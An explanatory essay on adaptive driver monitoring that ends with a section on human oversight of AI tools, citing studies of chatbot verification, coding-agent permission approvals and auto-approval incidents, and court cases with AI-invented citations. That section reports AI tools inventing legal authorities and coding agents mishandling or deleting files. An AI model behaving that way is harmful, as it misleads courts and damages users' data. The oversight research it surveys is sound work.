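Tesla counts strikeouts against the car. It suspends the feature after five strikeouts by "you or another driver of your vehicle", according to its manual. So if a teenager gets all five, both parents also lose the feature for a week, while a careless driver with a second car can still use it in that one. The advantage of counting by car is that the maker doesn't have to identify anyone's face.

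A lockout can reasonably apply to the car, because the person who ignored the alerts is usually still at the wheel. A suspension makes more sense if it follows the person. Cars that already recognise a driver's phone or stored profile could assign most strikeouts correctly, though a careless driver might borrow someone else's profile. When the car can't identify the driver, it should count the strikeout against the car, or drivers could easily evade the rule. Owners can also limit the problem when lending a Tesla by using Valet Mode, which the manual lists among the settings that restrict self-driving.

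Some strikes will be mistakes. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* says the monitor may alert an attentive driver or miss an inattentive one. An attentive driver can usually respond before a false alert becomes a lockout, but some won't understand what they need to do. In eight of the nine lockouts with usable video in the Tesla study, the driver had a hand on the wheel when the first alert appeared. These drivers then let the alarms continue, so most were probably not paying attention. A few may have thought they were already doing what the alert required.

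Requiring several strikes before a suspension protects drivers against random errors, but not against errors that recur for the same person. Suppose a driver makes two trips a day, and each has a 1% chance of ending in a mistaken strike. The chance of five mistaken strikes in a week is less than one in a million. But if the monitor reads a driver's eyes so badly that half of their trips end in a strike, they will very probably reach five in the first week. When strikes accumulate quickly, the maker should therefore check whether the cause is a sensor fault or misconduct before imposing a suspension. The lockouts can continue during the check.

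Tesla's lower limit for older cars is questionable for the same reason. According to Tesla's Model S manual, cars that monitor drivers only through the steering wheel suspend the feature after three strikeouts. A stricter limit makes some sense, because a weak sensor misses many lapses and each strike may indicate several that went undetected. But steering sensors also produce many false alerts, so these owners can lose the feature after fewer strikeouts even though the evidence against them is less reliable.

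Neither manual describes a way to appeal. Drivers can see on the touchscreen how many strikeouts they have left, but not the evidence for the ones they have received. The car could store a few seconds of cabin video and the alert record from each strikeout, and let the driver decide whether to send them to a human reviewer. A lockout needs no appeal because it ends with the drive. A week's suspension may be over before anyone reviews it, so the maker would have to answer within a day or two, or at least remove a mistaken strikeout from the record and refund the lost time. Tesla doesn't pause billing during a suspension, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Revokes Man’s Full Self-Driving For 5 Days*, so a wrongly suspended subscriber pays for a feature they can't use.

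The maker should remove the feature permanently only on the strongest evidence, and a person should make that decision. Tesla may disable the feature on the car when someone uses a device to defeat the monitoring, and may also ban that person from using it in the future. A clear image of a weight hanging from the steering wheel is good evidence of intent, but a camera losing sight of the driver's eyes is not. If the owner later sells the car, the ban should stay with the person who used the device, and the maker should restore the feature for the buyer.

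## Adjusting monitoring to a driver's state and history

Suspensions and bans respond to a bad record after the driver has caused harm or nearly caused it. A car could also use the record sooner, by waiting only two or three seconds before reminding a driver who often looks away, and a little longer for a more careful driver. Such adaptive monitoring can respond to four things that change at very different speeds.

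| What the car adapts to | Example | How fast it changes | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present state | Braking earlier while the driver looks down | Seconds to minutes | The sensor misses the state |
| Personal baseline | Learning how wide this driver's eyes normally open | Hardly at all, once learned | The car learns from a driver who is already drowsy |
| Record | Sending reminders sooner after several lapses | Days to weeks | The record is out of date or belongs to someone else |
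| Road conditions | Allowing only short glances near a junction | Seconds | The car misjudges the road |

Cars on the road already adjust their monitoring to the driver to some extent, though makers keep the rules secret. In the month-long Tesla study, Mueller and colleagues found that the timing of the warnings depended on what the driver was doing and what was happening on the road. In one escalated alert, the silent first phase lasted only 0.07 seconds instead of the usual 13 or so. Two of the three sequences that jumped straight to the lockout came in the first week, but so did just over half of all the escalated alerts, so the dates don't suggest that the car was responding to the driver's lengthening record. Without knowing the rule, outsiders can't tell whether a jump protected someone in sudden danger or followed a sensor error.

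### From a glance to a reminder

An adaptive monitor repeats the same cycle while the feature is on. It measures where the driver's eyes and hands are, estimates whether the driver is attentive, and uses that estimate and the driver's record to choose a threshold. If the driver has crossed the threshold, the monitor acts. It then updates the record.

AttenD, an algorithm published by researchers in Sweden, estimates whether a driver is distracted. *Comparison of Two Eye-Gaze Based Real-Time Driver Distraction Detection Algorithms*, by Kircher, Ahlstrom and Kircher, describes and tests it. AttenD keeps a buffer of up to two seconds, which drains while the driver looks away from the road scene. Glances at the mirrors or speedometer don't drain it for the first second. The buffer starts refilling 0.1 seconds after the driver looks back at the road, because the eyes have to refocus and the mind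 has to leave the other task. When the buffer reaches zero, AttenD classifies the driver as distracted. The car then gives a warning if it is travelling faster than 50 km/h and the driver isn't signalling, braking or steering sharply.

The fatal Ford crash in San Antonio shows what a buffer adds, because no single glance was long enough to set off a simple timer. At the start of the last five seconds, the driver looked at the screen for 1.4 seconds, at the road for 0.4 and at the screen again for 1.6. Suppose the buffer was full at the start and refills as fast as it drains. The first glance leaves 0.6 seconds in it, and the look at the road raises that to 0.9. The second glance empties it 2.3 seconds before the crash, when the car was about 77 metres away. At 75 miles an hour, that was too late to stop but left time to brake hard. The driver had spent much of the previous half-minute looking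 away, so a real buffer would probably have run out sooner.

A single buffer works poorly when drivers have good reason to look away from the road ahead. Miller, Herbers and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Methods to Measure Attentiveness through Driver Monitoring*, developed buffer algorithms using recordings of 24 people's everyday driving. Their original version sometimes classed drivers as inattentive when they were turning at a junction or checking the next lane. They found that the car's speed was important for interpreting a glance.

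The successor to AttenD deals with this by using several buffers. In *Towards a Context-Dependent Multi-Buffer Driver Distraction Detection Algorithm* (Ahlström, Georgoulas and Kircher, 2021), how much a driver needs to look at each place depends on the road and the speed. Near a slip road the driver has to check the sides and mirrors more often, and at lower speeds the speedometer matters less. *Survey and Synthesis of State of the Art in Driver Monitoring* explains that a driver counts as inattentive if any buffer runs empty. Someone who stares straight ahead while other cars are merging can therefore count as inattentive, although the original AttenD would have rated that driver perfectly attentive. Ahlström and colleagues tried the new version on 16 bus drivers in a simulator, to make sure they were attentive before they took back control from an automated bus.

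### Keeping a record

A car can store a driver's record as a Beta distribution, which gives a probability to every possible lapse rate. The distribution is defined by two running counts, a and b, and its average is a / (a + b). For example, the car might check once a minute whether the driver is disengaged, adding one to a for each lapse and one to b for each clean check.

Each driver's estimated lapse rate starts at Beta(1, 19), equivalent to one lapse in 20 checks. After 40 real checks, one driver has had six lapses and another has had none.

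| | New driver | Six lapses in 40 checks | No lapses in 40 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Beta(1, 19) | Beta(7, 53) | Beta(1, 59) |
| Estimated lapse rate | 5% | 11.7% | 1.7% |
| 95% range | 0% to 18% | 5% to 21% | 0% to 6% |
| First reminder after looking away for | 3.5 s | 2.7 s | 4 s |
| Slowdown, if the driver keeps looking away, at | 12 s | 10 s | 15 s |

The times in the last two rows are also invented. The right-hand column is the safeguard floor, so this car never waits more than 4 seconds to send a reminder or 15 seconds to slow down, however long the driver's record. Both limits are stricter than the UN regulation's 5 and 18 seconds.

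After only forty minutes of driving, there is still about a one-in-20 chance that the driver with no lapses has a true lapse rate above 5%, which is one reason to keep the settings fairly close together.

The record also affects how to interpret an ambiguous reading. Suppose a camera reading is 19 times as likely from a disengaged driver as from an attentive one. The probability of disengagement is then 72% for the driver with six lapses, but only 24% for the driver with none. With much stronger evidence, the record hardly matters. If the driver's eyes have been closed for three seconds, and that is 1,000 times as likely from a disengaged driver, the probabilities are 99% and 94%. A good record may therefore be a reason to give a driver the benefit of the doubt about a glance, but not about closed eyes.

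Giving equal weight to all of a driver's past checks can be dangerous, because the estimate then reacts slowly when the driver becomes less alert. After 1,000 clean checks, or about 17 hours of driving, the estimated chance of a lapse falls to 0.1%. If that driver then becomes drowsy and fails every check, it takes 53 lapses to bring the estimate back to the 5% that a new driver starts with. The maker can reduce this to three lapses by scaling down the old counts so that they never add up to more than 60.

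The car should also count lapses in the same way for everyone. If it counted reminders instead, the driver with the 2.7-second limit would collect more of them without behaving any worse, and the extra reminders would look like evidence that the stricter limit was needed. Mueller and colleagues suggest, in what they call a speculative idea, also recording how often reminders come within a trip, how far they escalate, what the driver does afterwards and how long it has been since the last one. Nobody has yet published a test of whether the same drivers stay inattentive from week to week, so it is unclear how well a record from earlier trips would predict later inattention.

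### Learning what is normal for one person

Some adjustment to the individual driver is hard to avoid. One driver's eyes can be no wider open when alert than another's are when drowsy, and people scan the road differently. Kircher and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm that classed drivers as distracted by something they were looking at if less than 58% of their gaze over a minute fell on the centre of the road, and as distracted by their thoughts if more than 92% did. In ordinary driving, people averaged 70% to 80% in a road study but over 90% in a simulator. A fixed limit of 92% could easily class people who are driving normally as distracted.

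Puertas-Ramirez, Fernandez-Matellan and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Non-Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals*, tried to learn how each driver's body behaves. Four men drove a partially automated Toyota Prius on public highways while wearing a wristband that recorded their pulse, skin conductance, skin temperature and movement. A co-pilot took them through 16 scenarios, some of which included induced inattention or an unexpected event. Software then assigned each 30-second stretch of data to one of four levels of awareness.

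Models trained on a driver's own data were right 92.68% of the time for that driver, compared with about 54% for models trained on data from the other three men. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

The true gap between the personal and general models may be much smaller. The researchers started a new 30-second window every three seconds, so neighbouring windows share 27 seconds of data. They then randomly assigned 70% of the windows to training. About 91% of the test windows would therefore have had an immediate neighbour in the training set, and a personal model could do well by recognising data it had mostly seen before. The general models were tested on drivers they had never seen, so they lacked this advantage. Their accuracy rose to between 82% and 91% when the researchers added some of the test driver's data to the training set, but we would expect that rise whether the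 models had learned about the driver or had only recognised overlapping windows.

Each man also took part in a single intensive session. A personal model that works one day may fail on another, when the driver has slept badly or has the heating on. It would be fairer to train a model on one day's drive and test it on another's, but results from four men of similar background would still be weak evidence about drivers in general. The study does show that an average can hide large differences, since the general models recognised 96% of one man's periods of lowest awareness and 49% of another's.

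Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues recommend starting with a general model and personalising it as data accumulate. This seems sensible for eye and head tracking too, as long as the driver is alert while the system establishes a baseline. Euro NCAP allows a learning period of up to ten minutes at the start of every journey for detecting impairment. If the driver is already drowsy when setting off, the system could record drooping eyelids as normal. Storing a baseline from earlier trips would guard against this, because the system could then detect that the driver's eyelids are lower than usual.

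### Stricter settings while the driver is distracted or drowsy

Adapting to the driver's present state is the least controversial kind of adaptation, and Euro NCAP already rewards it. In what it calls high-sensitivity mode, a car's crash-avoidance systems act earlier to compensate for a distracted or impaired driver, with crash warnings or braking starting at least 0.2 seconds sooner. Lane support can also become more or less sensitive. The car must keep a distracted driver in the lane, but for an attentive driver it reduces the sensitivity and may stop intervening altogether. A careful driver therefore gets fewer steering corrections without first having to build up a record.

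After a distraction, the higher-sensitivity mode must last at least two seconds beyond the end of the lapse. For drowsiness, it lasts until the journey ends or the monitor finds that the driver is alert again. Euro NCAP accepts the earlier ending only if the car can also detect microsleeps and sleep. This condition is wise because a drowsy person may perk up for a minute after an alarm. Drivers cannot restore the normal setting by hand.

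Some adaptations to drowsiness are counterproductive. In a 2025 letter to Tesla, Tanya Topka, director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, questioned a function that would prompt drivers presumed to be drowsy to switch on Full Self-Driving (Supervised). She asked how Tesla reconciled this with owner's manuals that require an attentive driver, and warned that it could encourage overreliance on the system. She also cited a public statement by Tesla or one of its representatives that an upcoming update would "reduce the need for driver attention".

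Euro NCAP allows a car to switch on steering and speed assistance when the driver falls asleep. It treats this assistance as an intervention for someone who has already lost control, along with an urgent warning and, if the driver doesn't respond, an emergency stop. For a driver who is only drowsy, it accepts a suggestion of nearby rest areas as the warning.

### What trials have measured

Researchers have mostly measured where drivers look or how fast they respond, not whether they crash. Kircher and colleagues lent seven people a Saab that applied AttenD and vibrated the seat when the buffer ran out. For about ten days the system only recorded when it would have warned the driver, and for the next three weeks it gave the warnings. The drivers looked back at the road no faster after a real warning than after one that was only recorded. Because there were only seven drivers, the researchers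 ran no statistical tests. They had also excluded anyone with glasses, a beard or heavy mascara.

They also advise researchers to study the most extreme glances as well as the average, since a safer pattern might appear only in the extremes. In this trial, the share of very long glances fell slightly. That matters more for the least vigilant drivers than the unchanged average, but it is weak evidence because the trial had only seven people.

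Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency, describes a better-designed road trial, which also aimed to reduce long glances away from the road. Drivers had no warnings, then warnings, then none again, so the trial can show whether they keep their better habits after the warnings stop. Designers need to know this before they let an adaptive system give fewer warnings, because a driver who looks at the road only when reminded will do worse with fewer reminders.

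Researchers have studied adaptive timing more in cars that let the driver do something else until the car requests a takeover. *Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) reports two simulator studies of these requests. In one, 37 people had 4, 8 or 12 seconds to take over. In the other, 29 people saw the request on the windscreen or on a console display. Both studies used rural and urban roads and kept people busy with tasks such as typing. Based on the results, Gomaa and colleagues propose giving drivers more time and using the windscreen for harmless events in complex surroundings, and giving them less time and using the console for hazardous events in simple surroundings.

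These proposals are derived from comparing fixed settings, so they still need to be tested against a system that never adapts. They also don't fully apply to partial automation, where the driver is supposed to be watching already and the car often doesn't detect that it needs help. Gomaa and colleagues cite an older finding that drivers responded quickly to urgent requests on straight roads, but on bends they responded more slowly to urgent requests than to non-urgent ones. With either kind of automation, making an alert more forceful for a driver with a bad record may therefore slow their response in the middle of a bend.

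No published trial seems to have compared crashes under adaptive and fixed monitoring. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in major collisions, a trial would need about 350 such collisions in the group with fixed monitoring. At the rate Tesla reports for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), one per 5.3 million miles, that means about 1.9 billion miles in each group. Few fleets other than Tesla's could supply that many miles. Smaller makers could instead count emergency braking and near-crashes, which are far more common, but drivers who avoid near-crashes don't necessarily avoid the rare serious crashes.

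### Whether a good record should earn looser monitoring

Few people oppose tightening the settings after lapses, but loosening them for good behaviour is more contentious. Elon Musk has proposed a strong version of loosening. Hawkins reports in *The government has questions about Elon Musk's Full Self-Driving tweet* that NHTSA asked questions after Musk announced a plan to let some drivers switch off the steering-wheel warnings.

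The argument for rewarding careful drivers with fewer alerts is that they get most of the pointless ones, since nearly all of their alerts are false when the sensor is mediocre. A system that adjusted to their record would annoy them less, and fewer of them would give up the feature. The reward might also encourage other drivers to improve.

Rewarding a careful driver by raising the alert limit from 3.5 to four seconds helps her less than it seems. Han and colleagues' figures for ordinary roads imply that a 3.5-second limit alerts drivers only once every 35 minutes on average, so a careful driver already gets few alerts. The longer limit can also lengthen her lapses. If she would otherwise look away for six seconds and looks up one second after any alert, her lapse lasts 5 seconds instead of 4.5. If risk grows with the square of the lapse's length, that lapse becomes 23% more dangerous. The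 fair comparison is with her own risk under the stricter setting, even though she may still be much safer than the average driver because she lapses a third as often.

A driver's good record may also stop predicting her behavior once the settings change. If she earned it while the car was reminding her after 3.5 seconds, it can't show how she would behave if the car waited ten. The heaviest users will build up long records fastest, but in the Volvo study they were distracted for nearly a third of the time they had Pilot Assist on. A driver with a good record can also be less alert after a bad night's sleep.

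Drivers could also learn to produce a good record. Monitoring based on escalated alerts would have loosened for the drivers in the Tesla study just as they became less attentive. Measuring the total time drivers spend looking away would make the record harder to manipulate, but drivers who know that monitoring loosens after a month could still pay attention only until then.

A driver's good record can reasonably affect the style and timing of reminders. The car could begin with a short vibration for a careful driver and add a chime for a careless one, or it could give the careful driver an extra half second if the delay stays within the minimum safeguard for all drivers. A good record should not change how the car detects drowsiness, what it does when something blocks the camera, or when it finally slows down. Careful drivers seldom reach those stages, so relaxing them would add hardly any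 comfort and would remove protection when they need it.

The settings should also tighten faster than they loosen, because a few unnecessary reminders do less harm than a missed period of drowsiness. The Beta update already does this for most drivers. One lapse doubles the estimate for the driver with no lapses, from 1.7% to 3.3%, while one clean check lowers the estimate for the driver with six lapses only from 11.7% to 11.5%. The second driver needs 80 clean checks to return to 5%.

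With a poor sensor, this asymmetry can keep attentive drivers on the strictest setting. Suppose a maker restores the normal setting only after 80 clean checks in a row. If the monitor wrongly flags an attentive driver at 5% of checks, her chance of passing any given 80 in a row is about 2%, and she may never return to the normal setting. At a false-positive rate of 0.2%, the chance is 85%. A maker with a mediocre sensor should therefore require a low rate of lapses over a long period rather than an unbroken run of clean checks.

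### Easing off in light traffic

Carmakers may also relax monitoring based on road conditions, and Tesla appears to have done this for phone use. In December 2025, Musk was asked on X whether drivers could text while using version 14.2.1 of Full Self-Driving, and he replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Tesla's terms still required supervision months later. Rogelberg (2025), in *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text*, notes that texting at the wheel is illegal almost everywhere in the United States, with Montana an exception. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Allows Texting While Using FSD In Certain Situations* (2025) explains that "allowing" meant only that the car would not warn the driver or switch the feature off. Tesla did not take on liability for what happened while the driver was texting.

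Careful drivers do something similar. *Drivers' Attention Strategies before Eyes-off-Road in Different Traffic Scenarios* describes driving as partly self-paced, with people deciding when to look away based on how demanding they expect the road to be. A monitor with the same limit for an empty motorway and a busy junction does not account for the difference in risk. Euro NCAP allows for this difference by letting carmakers extend a 3-second limit to 4.5 seconds in easy conditions when assistance is on.

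Giving a driver an extra second and a half is very different from permitting them to write a message. Mueller told Rogelberg that encouraging drivers to text would mean existing safety assessments "don't apply anymore", because those assessments depend on the driver supervising. Tesla's collision figures come largely from drivers whose cars were repeatedly prompting them to watch the road, so they are poor evidence for what happens when the prompts stop.

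Letting the car judge the traffic creates a further problem, because it uses the same cameras to check whether the road is clear and to determine when to brake. If the cameras miss a lorry stopped across the lane, the car will not slow down and will also treat the road as empty. It will then monitor the driver least closely when only the driver could prevent the crash.

The danger is much smaller when the car uses traffic conditions only to shorten the limit. It could do so near junctions, schools and roadworks that are on its map, or when it detects a pedestrian, and keep the normal limit everywhere else. If the cameras miss a hazard, the normal limit still applies. A maker that also wants to relax the limit should not relax it beyond the safeguard floor, or at all for phone use.

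### New drivers, shared cars and privacy

A new driver has no record, and assuming the average lapse rate is risky. The maker could instead base the threshold on a high but plausible estimate, such as the lapse rate that a driver has only a 5% chance of exceeding. That rate is about 15% for a new driver, 19% for the driver with six lapses in 40 checks and 5% for the one with none. New drivers would start close to the strictest setting and move to the normal one within an hour or so of attentive driving.

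When people share a car, their records get mixed together unless the car can identify who is driving. If the two drivers in the example were a teenager and a parent sharing one record, that record would be Beta(7, 93), which gives an estimate of 7%. That is too low for the teenager and four times too high for the parent. A phone or a stored profile can usually tell them apart. Driving style helps little because the car does the steering under partial automation. When the car can't identify the driver, it should use the settings for a new driver, so that nobody gains by borrowing a key with no profile.

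An unfair record is harder to spot. Suppose the camera misreads a fully attentive driver's eyes at 15% of checks, perhaps because they are narrow. After 40 checks, his record will also show six lapses on average, and the car will treat him like the careless driver. The shorter limit will then give him more false alerts. Before tightening the settings, the car should check for a second sign of inattention, such as late steering corrections when he drives manually or a phone in his hand. The maker should also check whether drivers with certain facial features end up on the strict settings more often than their driving explains.

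To adapt to its drivers, the car must store information about them, some of it sensitive. Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues did not release their raw recordings because they could not fully anonymise them without damaging the data. A record of lapses reveals much less than such recordings. The Beta update needs only two numbers for each driver, so the car can discard the video after each check and keep the numbers and the driver's eyelid baseline on board. Drivers should be able to see and delete their record. Deleting it would return them to the settings for a new driver.

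## Designing oversight of AI tools for their least careful users

A lawyer who asks a chatbot for precedents has to supervise it much as a driver supervises steering assistance. The tool is usually right, the person has to catch its errors, and a long run without errors gives them little reason to keep checking. The same is true of a programmer who uses a coding agent, an AI tool that writes code and runs commands on the programmer's computer, often after asking permission. When a company gives its staff such a tool, some of them will read every line and others almost none.

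The main safeguards in a car have rough counterparts here.

| In the car | For an AI tool | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Evidence of review, such as which changes and sources the user opened and which errors they corrected | A user can open a page without understanding it |
| Attention reminders | Prompts to stop and check, after a long run of unedited acceptances or before a risky step | Users learn to click through |
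| Limits by road type | Actions that nobody may approve alone, or at all | Some legitimate work takes longer |
| Lockout and suspension | Temporary loss of automatic approval, or of the right to sign off important work | Users may move to another tool |

Drivers in the month-long Tesla study learned when to expect a reminder, and office workers would surely learn a fixed schedule too. Reminders should therefore depend on the risk of the next step or come at irregular times.

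### How much people differ in what they check

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer that was wrong half the time. A browser extension recorded which other sites they opened. Eighty-two people consulted a non-AI source on all six questions, and 63 never did. If everyone had been equally likely to check, at about 55% per question, only about six people would have checked every time and about two would never have checked. Whether an answer was checked therefore depended largely on the person, at least within one sitting. The researchers also found that people's existing views of chatbots influenced the decision to check more than the answers did.

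In a survey reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 94.7% of respondents said they verified chatbot answers some of the time, while 39 people said never and 14 said always. "Some of the time" would include someone who checks one answer in fifty.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) measured how access to a chatbot affects people's accuracy when the chatbot is wrong. They used seven reasoning puzzles whose obvious answers are incorrect. In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot that the researchers had rigged to give wrong answers about half the time. People working alone got 45.8% right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 79.8% of the time.

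That last figure overstates blind trust, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the obvious ones, which many people would have given anyway. The 14-point drop below the unaided group is a safer measure of the harm, though it includes puzzles on which people never opened the chat. The harm varied greatly between people. Those who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. In the second experiment, 170 of 485 people used the chatbot at most once, and its mistakes had no clear effect on them. Among the others, those with no time limit got only 20.4% right when the chatbot was wrong.

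Professionals also differ in how often wrong AI suggestions mislead them. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A hospital that assessed the two groups only on cases where the AI was right would have seen little difference between them.

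A recent trial of an AI for lung pathology had more reassuring results. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and that pathologists made an error by adopting its wrong output in 12 of them. The AI's mistakes therefore misled the pathologists about 10% of the time, which is a good result, though not as good as the 0.2% rate across all observations suggests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the outcome. An employer therefore can't assume that its staff resemble either the radiologists or the pathologists.

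### What users of coding agents approve

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this figure doesn't prove that users are careless. To test how well people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one prompt in each session with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that decline may reflect differences between testers, since those who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner.

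Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the experiment can't show how much testers differ. Perhaps everyone notices about one such command in seven, or perhaps one tester in seven notices nearly all of them and the rest notice none. An employer would redesign the prompt in the first case and choose its reviewers in the second.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on differences between people, though it relies on self-reports from 203 developers. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, such as running privileged commands or reading secret files. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, and 67% among the others. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference, but it doesn't support the idea that a careful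 code reviewer is careful about everything. Code review can't catch every harmful action, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

The developers also rated how much independence they gave their agents in 11 kinds of work, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained far more of the variation in these ratings (27.6%) than differences between kinds of work (2.1%), although neither accounted for the remaining 70%. Developers who gave their agents more independence also tended to approve more actions without checking them closely, and Wu and colleagues found no sign that they compensated with other safeguards.

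Automatic approval is a more deliberate choice. Anthropic says a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports from an earlier Anthropic study that new users let the agent approve everything in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of steps, compared with 5% for new users. Many had apparently switched from approving each step to watching and interrupting when needed, which is a reasonable way to supervise if they really are watching.

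*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files, and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt told the user too little. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains. Because the study covers only reported incidents, it can't show how often automatic approval causes damage.

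### Invented cases in court

Court records show unchecked AI output unusually clearly, because anyone who looks up an invented case will find that it doesn't exist. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* collects decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. The database held 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Vaquill (2026), a legal software company, reports that it held 2,184 by 10 October 2026.

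Many of these involve people without a lawyer, who may not know how to check a citation. Lawyers should know how, but Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 American decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI in those years, so the rise could reflect more use, more carelessness or more judges looking for invented cases.

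Lawyers who use specialist tools still need to check the answers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found invented or false content in 17% to 33% of answers from leading legal research tools. At 17%, a lawyer who relied on ten answers would have about a 16% chance that all were sound. Newer tools may do better, but Charlotin's database includes 2026 filings by lawyers who had used products from established legal publishers.

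Courts have begun to use some of the safeguards in the table. The same library describes a state court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. A signed statement is weak evidence of review, because a lawyer can sign without looking, just as a driver can keep a hand on the steering wheel without watching the road. A requirement to submit a copy of the relevant page of each case would be harder to satisfy without at least finding the case.

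Courts also take privileges away. In May 2026, Charlotin records, Georgia's Supreme Court responded to invented citations in a murder case, *Payne v. State*, by suspending the lawyer responsible from appearing before it for six months, ordering 12 hours of training and throwing out the trial court's order. The database lists both the prosecutor and the judge as having relied on the material, so the judge did not catch what the prosecutor had missed. In Alabama, a federal court ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 of the other side's fees and recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. Courts can impose such penalties only after somebody notices a bad filing.

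### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An employer can find out sooner by planting errors and counting how many each reviewer catches. Airports test X-ray screeners this way by adding images of weapons to pictures of real bags.

Suppose two people review an AI tool's output, and over a few weeks each receives 20 planted errors. The first catches 18 and the second catches 4. If 100 ordinary outputs contain 5 real faults, and real faults are as hard to spot as planted ones, the first reviewer misses 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 of them on average, and the second misses 5 × 0.8 = 4.

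Twenty errors give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's detection rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99% for the first reviewer and from about 6% to 44% for the second. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference between the two is real. An employer could often act after only five errors. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors has less than one chance in 2,000 of catching at most one of the first five, whereas one who catches 20% will do that badly about three times in four.

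The test has to resemble the real work. If the employer mixed all 20 errors into 100 ordinary outputs, more than a fifth of the items would be faulty, and reviewers would quickly become suspicious. Planting one error per 100 outputs hardly changes what they see and adds only 1% to their reading, but it takes 2,000 outputs to reach 20 errors. Since a reviewer who rejects everything will catch all 20, the employer must also count how many sound outputs each reviewer rejects.

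The planted errors should also vary in size. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI's ratings of teaching videos, and the experts who reviewed them detected 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. An employer that planted only glaring errors would therefore overestimate how well its staff catch errors. The experts agreed much less with the AI's wrong ratings than with its right ones, but they revised just 21% of their own ratings when the AI's were wrong and 17% when the AI's were right. A test should therefore record whether the reviewer stopped or corrected the output, because a reviewer who only doubts it still lets the error through.

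Planted errors must never do damage themselves. Anthropic changed only the text of the prompt its testers saw, so approving the dangerous command did not run it. A law firm could similarly put an invented case into a draft and have the software remove it before anyone can file the document.

The right remedy for the second reviewer depends on why they miss so much. They may have three times as many outputs to read, be working in an unfamiliar subject, or barely look at the outputs. One way to tell is to give them ten outputs with no deadline and say that some contain a fault. If they find most of the faults, they have the knowledge and the problem is attention or time. If they still find few, reminders to concentrate won't help, and they need training or different work.

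Immediate feedback is a sensible first step against inattention. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. The share of wrong AI answers that people rejected rose from 20.0% to 42.3%, though the experiment doesn't separate the effects of money and feedback. If the second reviewer, who also catches 20% of faults at first, improved by as much, they would still miss 2.9 of the 5 faults, nearly six times as many as the first reviewer.

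Meanwhile, someone else should approve the serious work that the second reviewer would otherwise approve. If both reviewers checked the same outputs, the first would provide nearly all the protection. Assuming their misses are independent, together they would miss 5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.4 faults on average, compared with 0.5 for the first reviewer alone. The second reviewer can keep approving drafts and other work that is easy to fix, and can regain approval of serious work by doing well on later planted errors. The company should tell staff that it plants errors and what happens after a poor result, or the test will look like a trap.

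The employer should consider the whole team, not only its weakest reviewer. In a team of ten with nine reviewers like the first and one like the second, each handling 100 outputs, the nine miss 4.5 faults between them and the one misses 4. Better tools for everyone could therefore prevent about as many errors as replacing the weak reviewer. But if the tool's output goes to customers, those served by the second reviewer face eight times the risk of a missed fault, which is a reason to set a minimum standard for every reviewer.

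### Whether strict prompts train people to click through

Strict oversight usually means more approval prompts, and people who see too many stop reading them. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* concludes that frequent, uninformative prompts lead people to allow everything. A driver has to trick the monitor to get around it, but a programmer can often turn the prompts off in the settings. A stricter tool could therefore leave its least careful users with no check.

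The objection is a good argument against prompting users more often, but fatigue explains only part of the problem. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Fewer prompts might at best bring people back to that level. The prompts also have to be worth reading, and the worst actions need a safeguard that works even when nobody reads the prompts.

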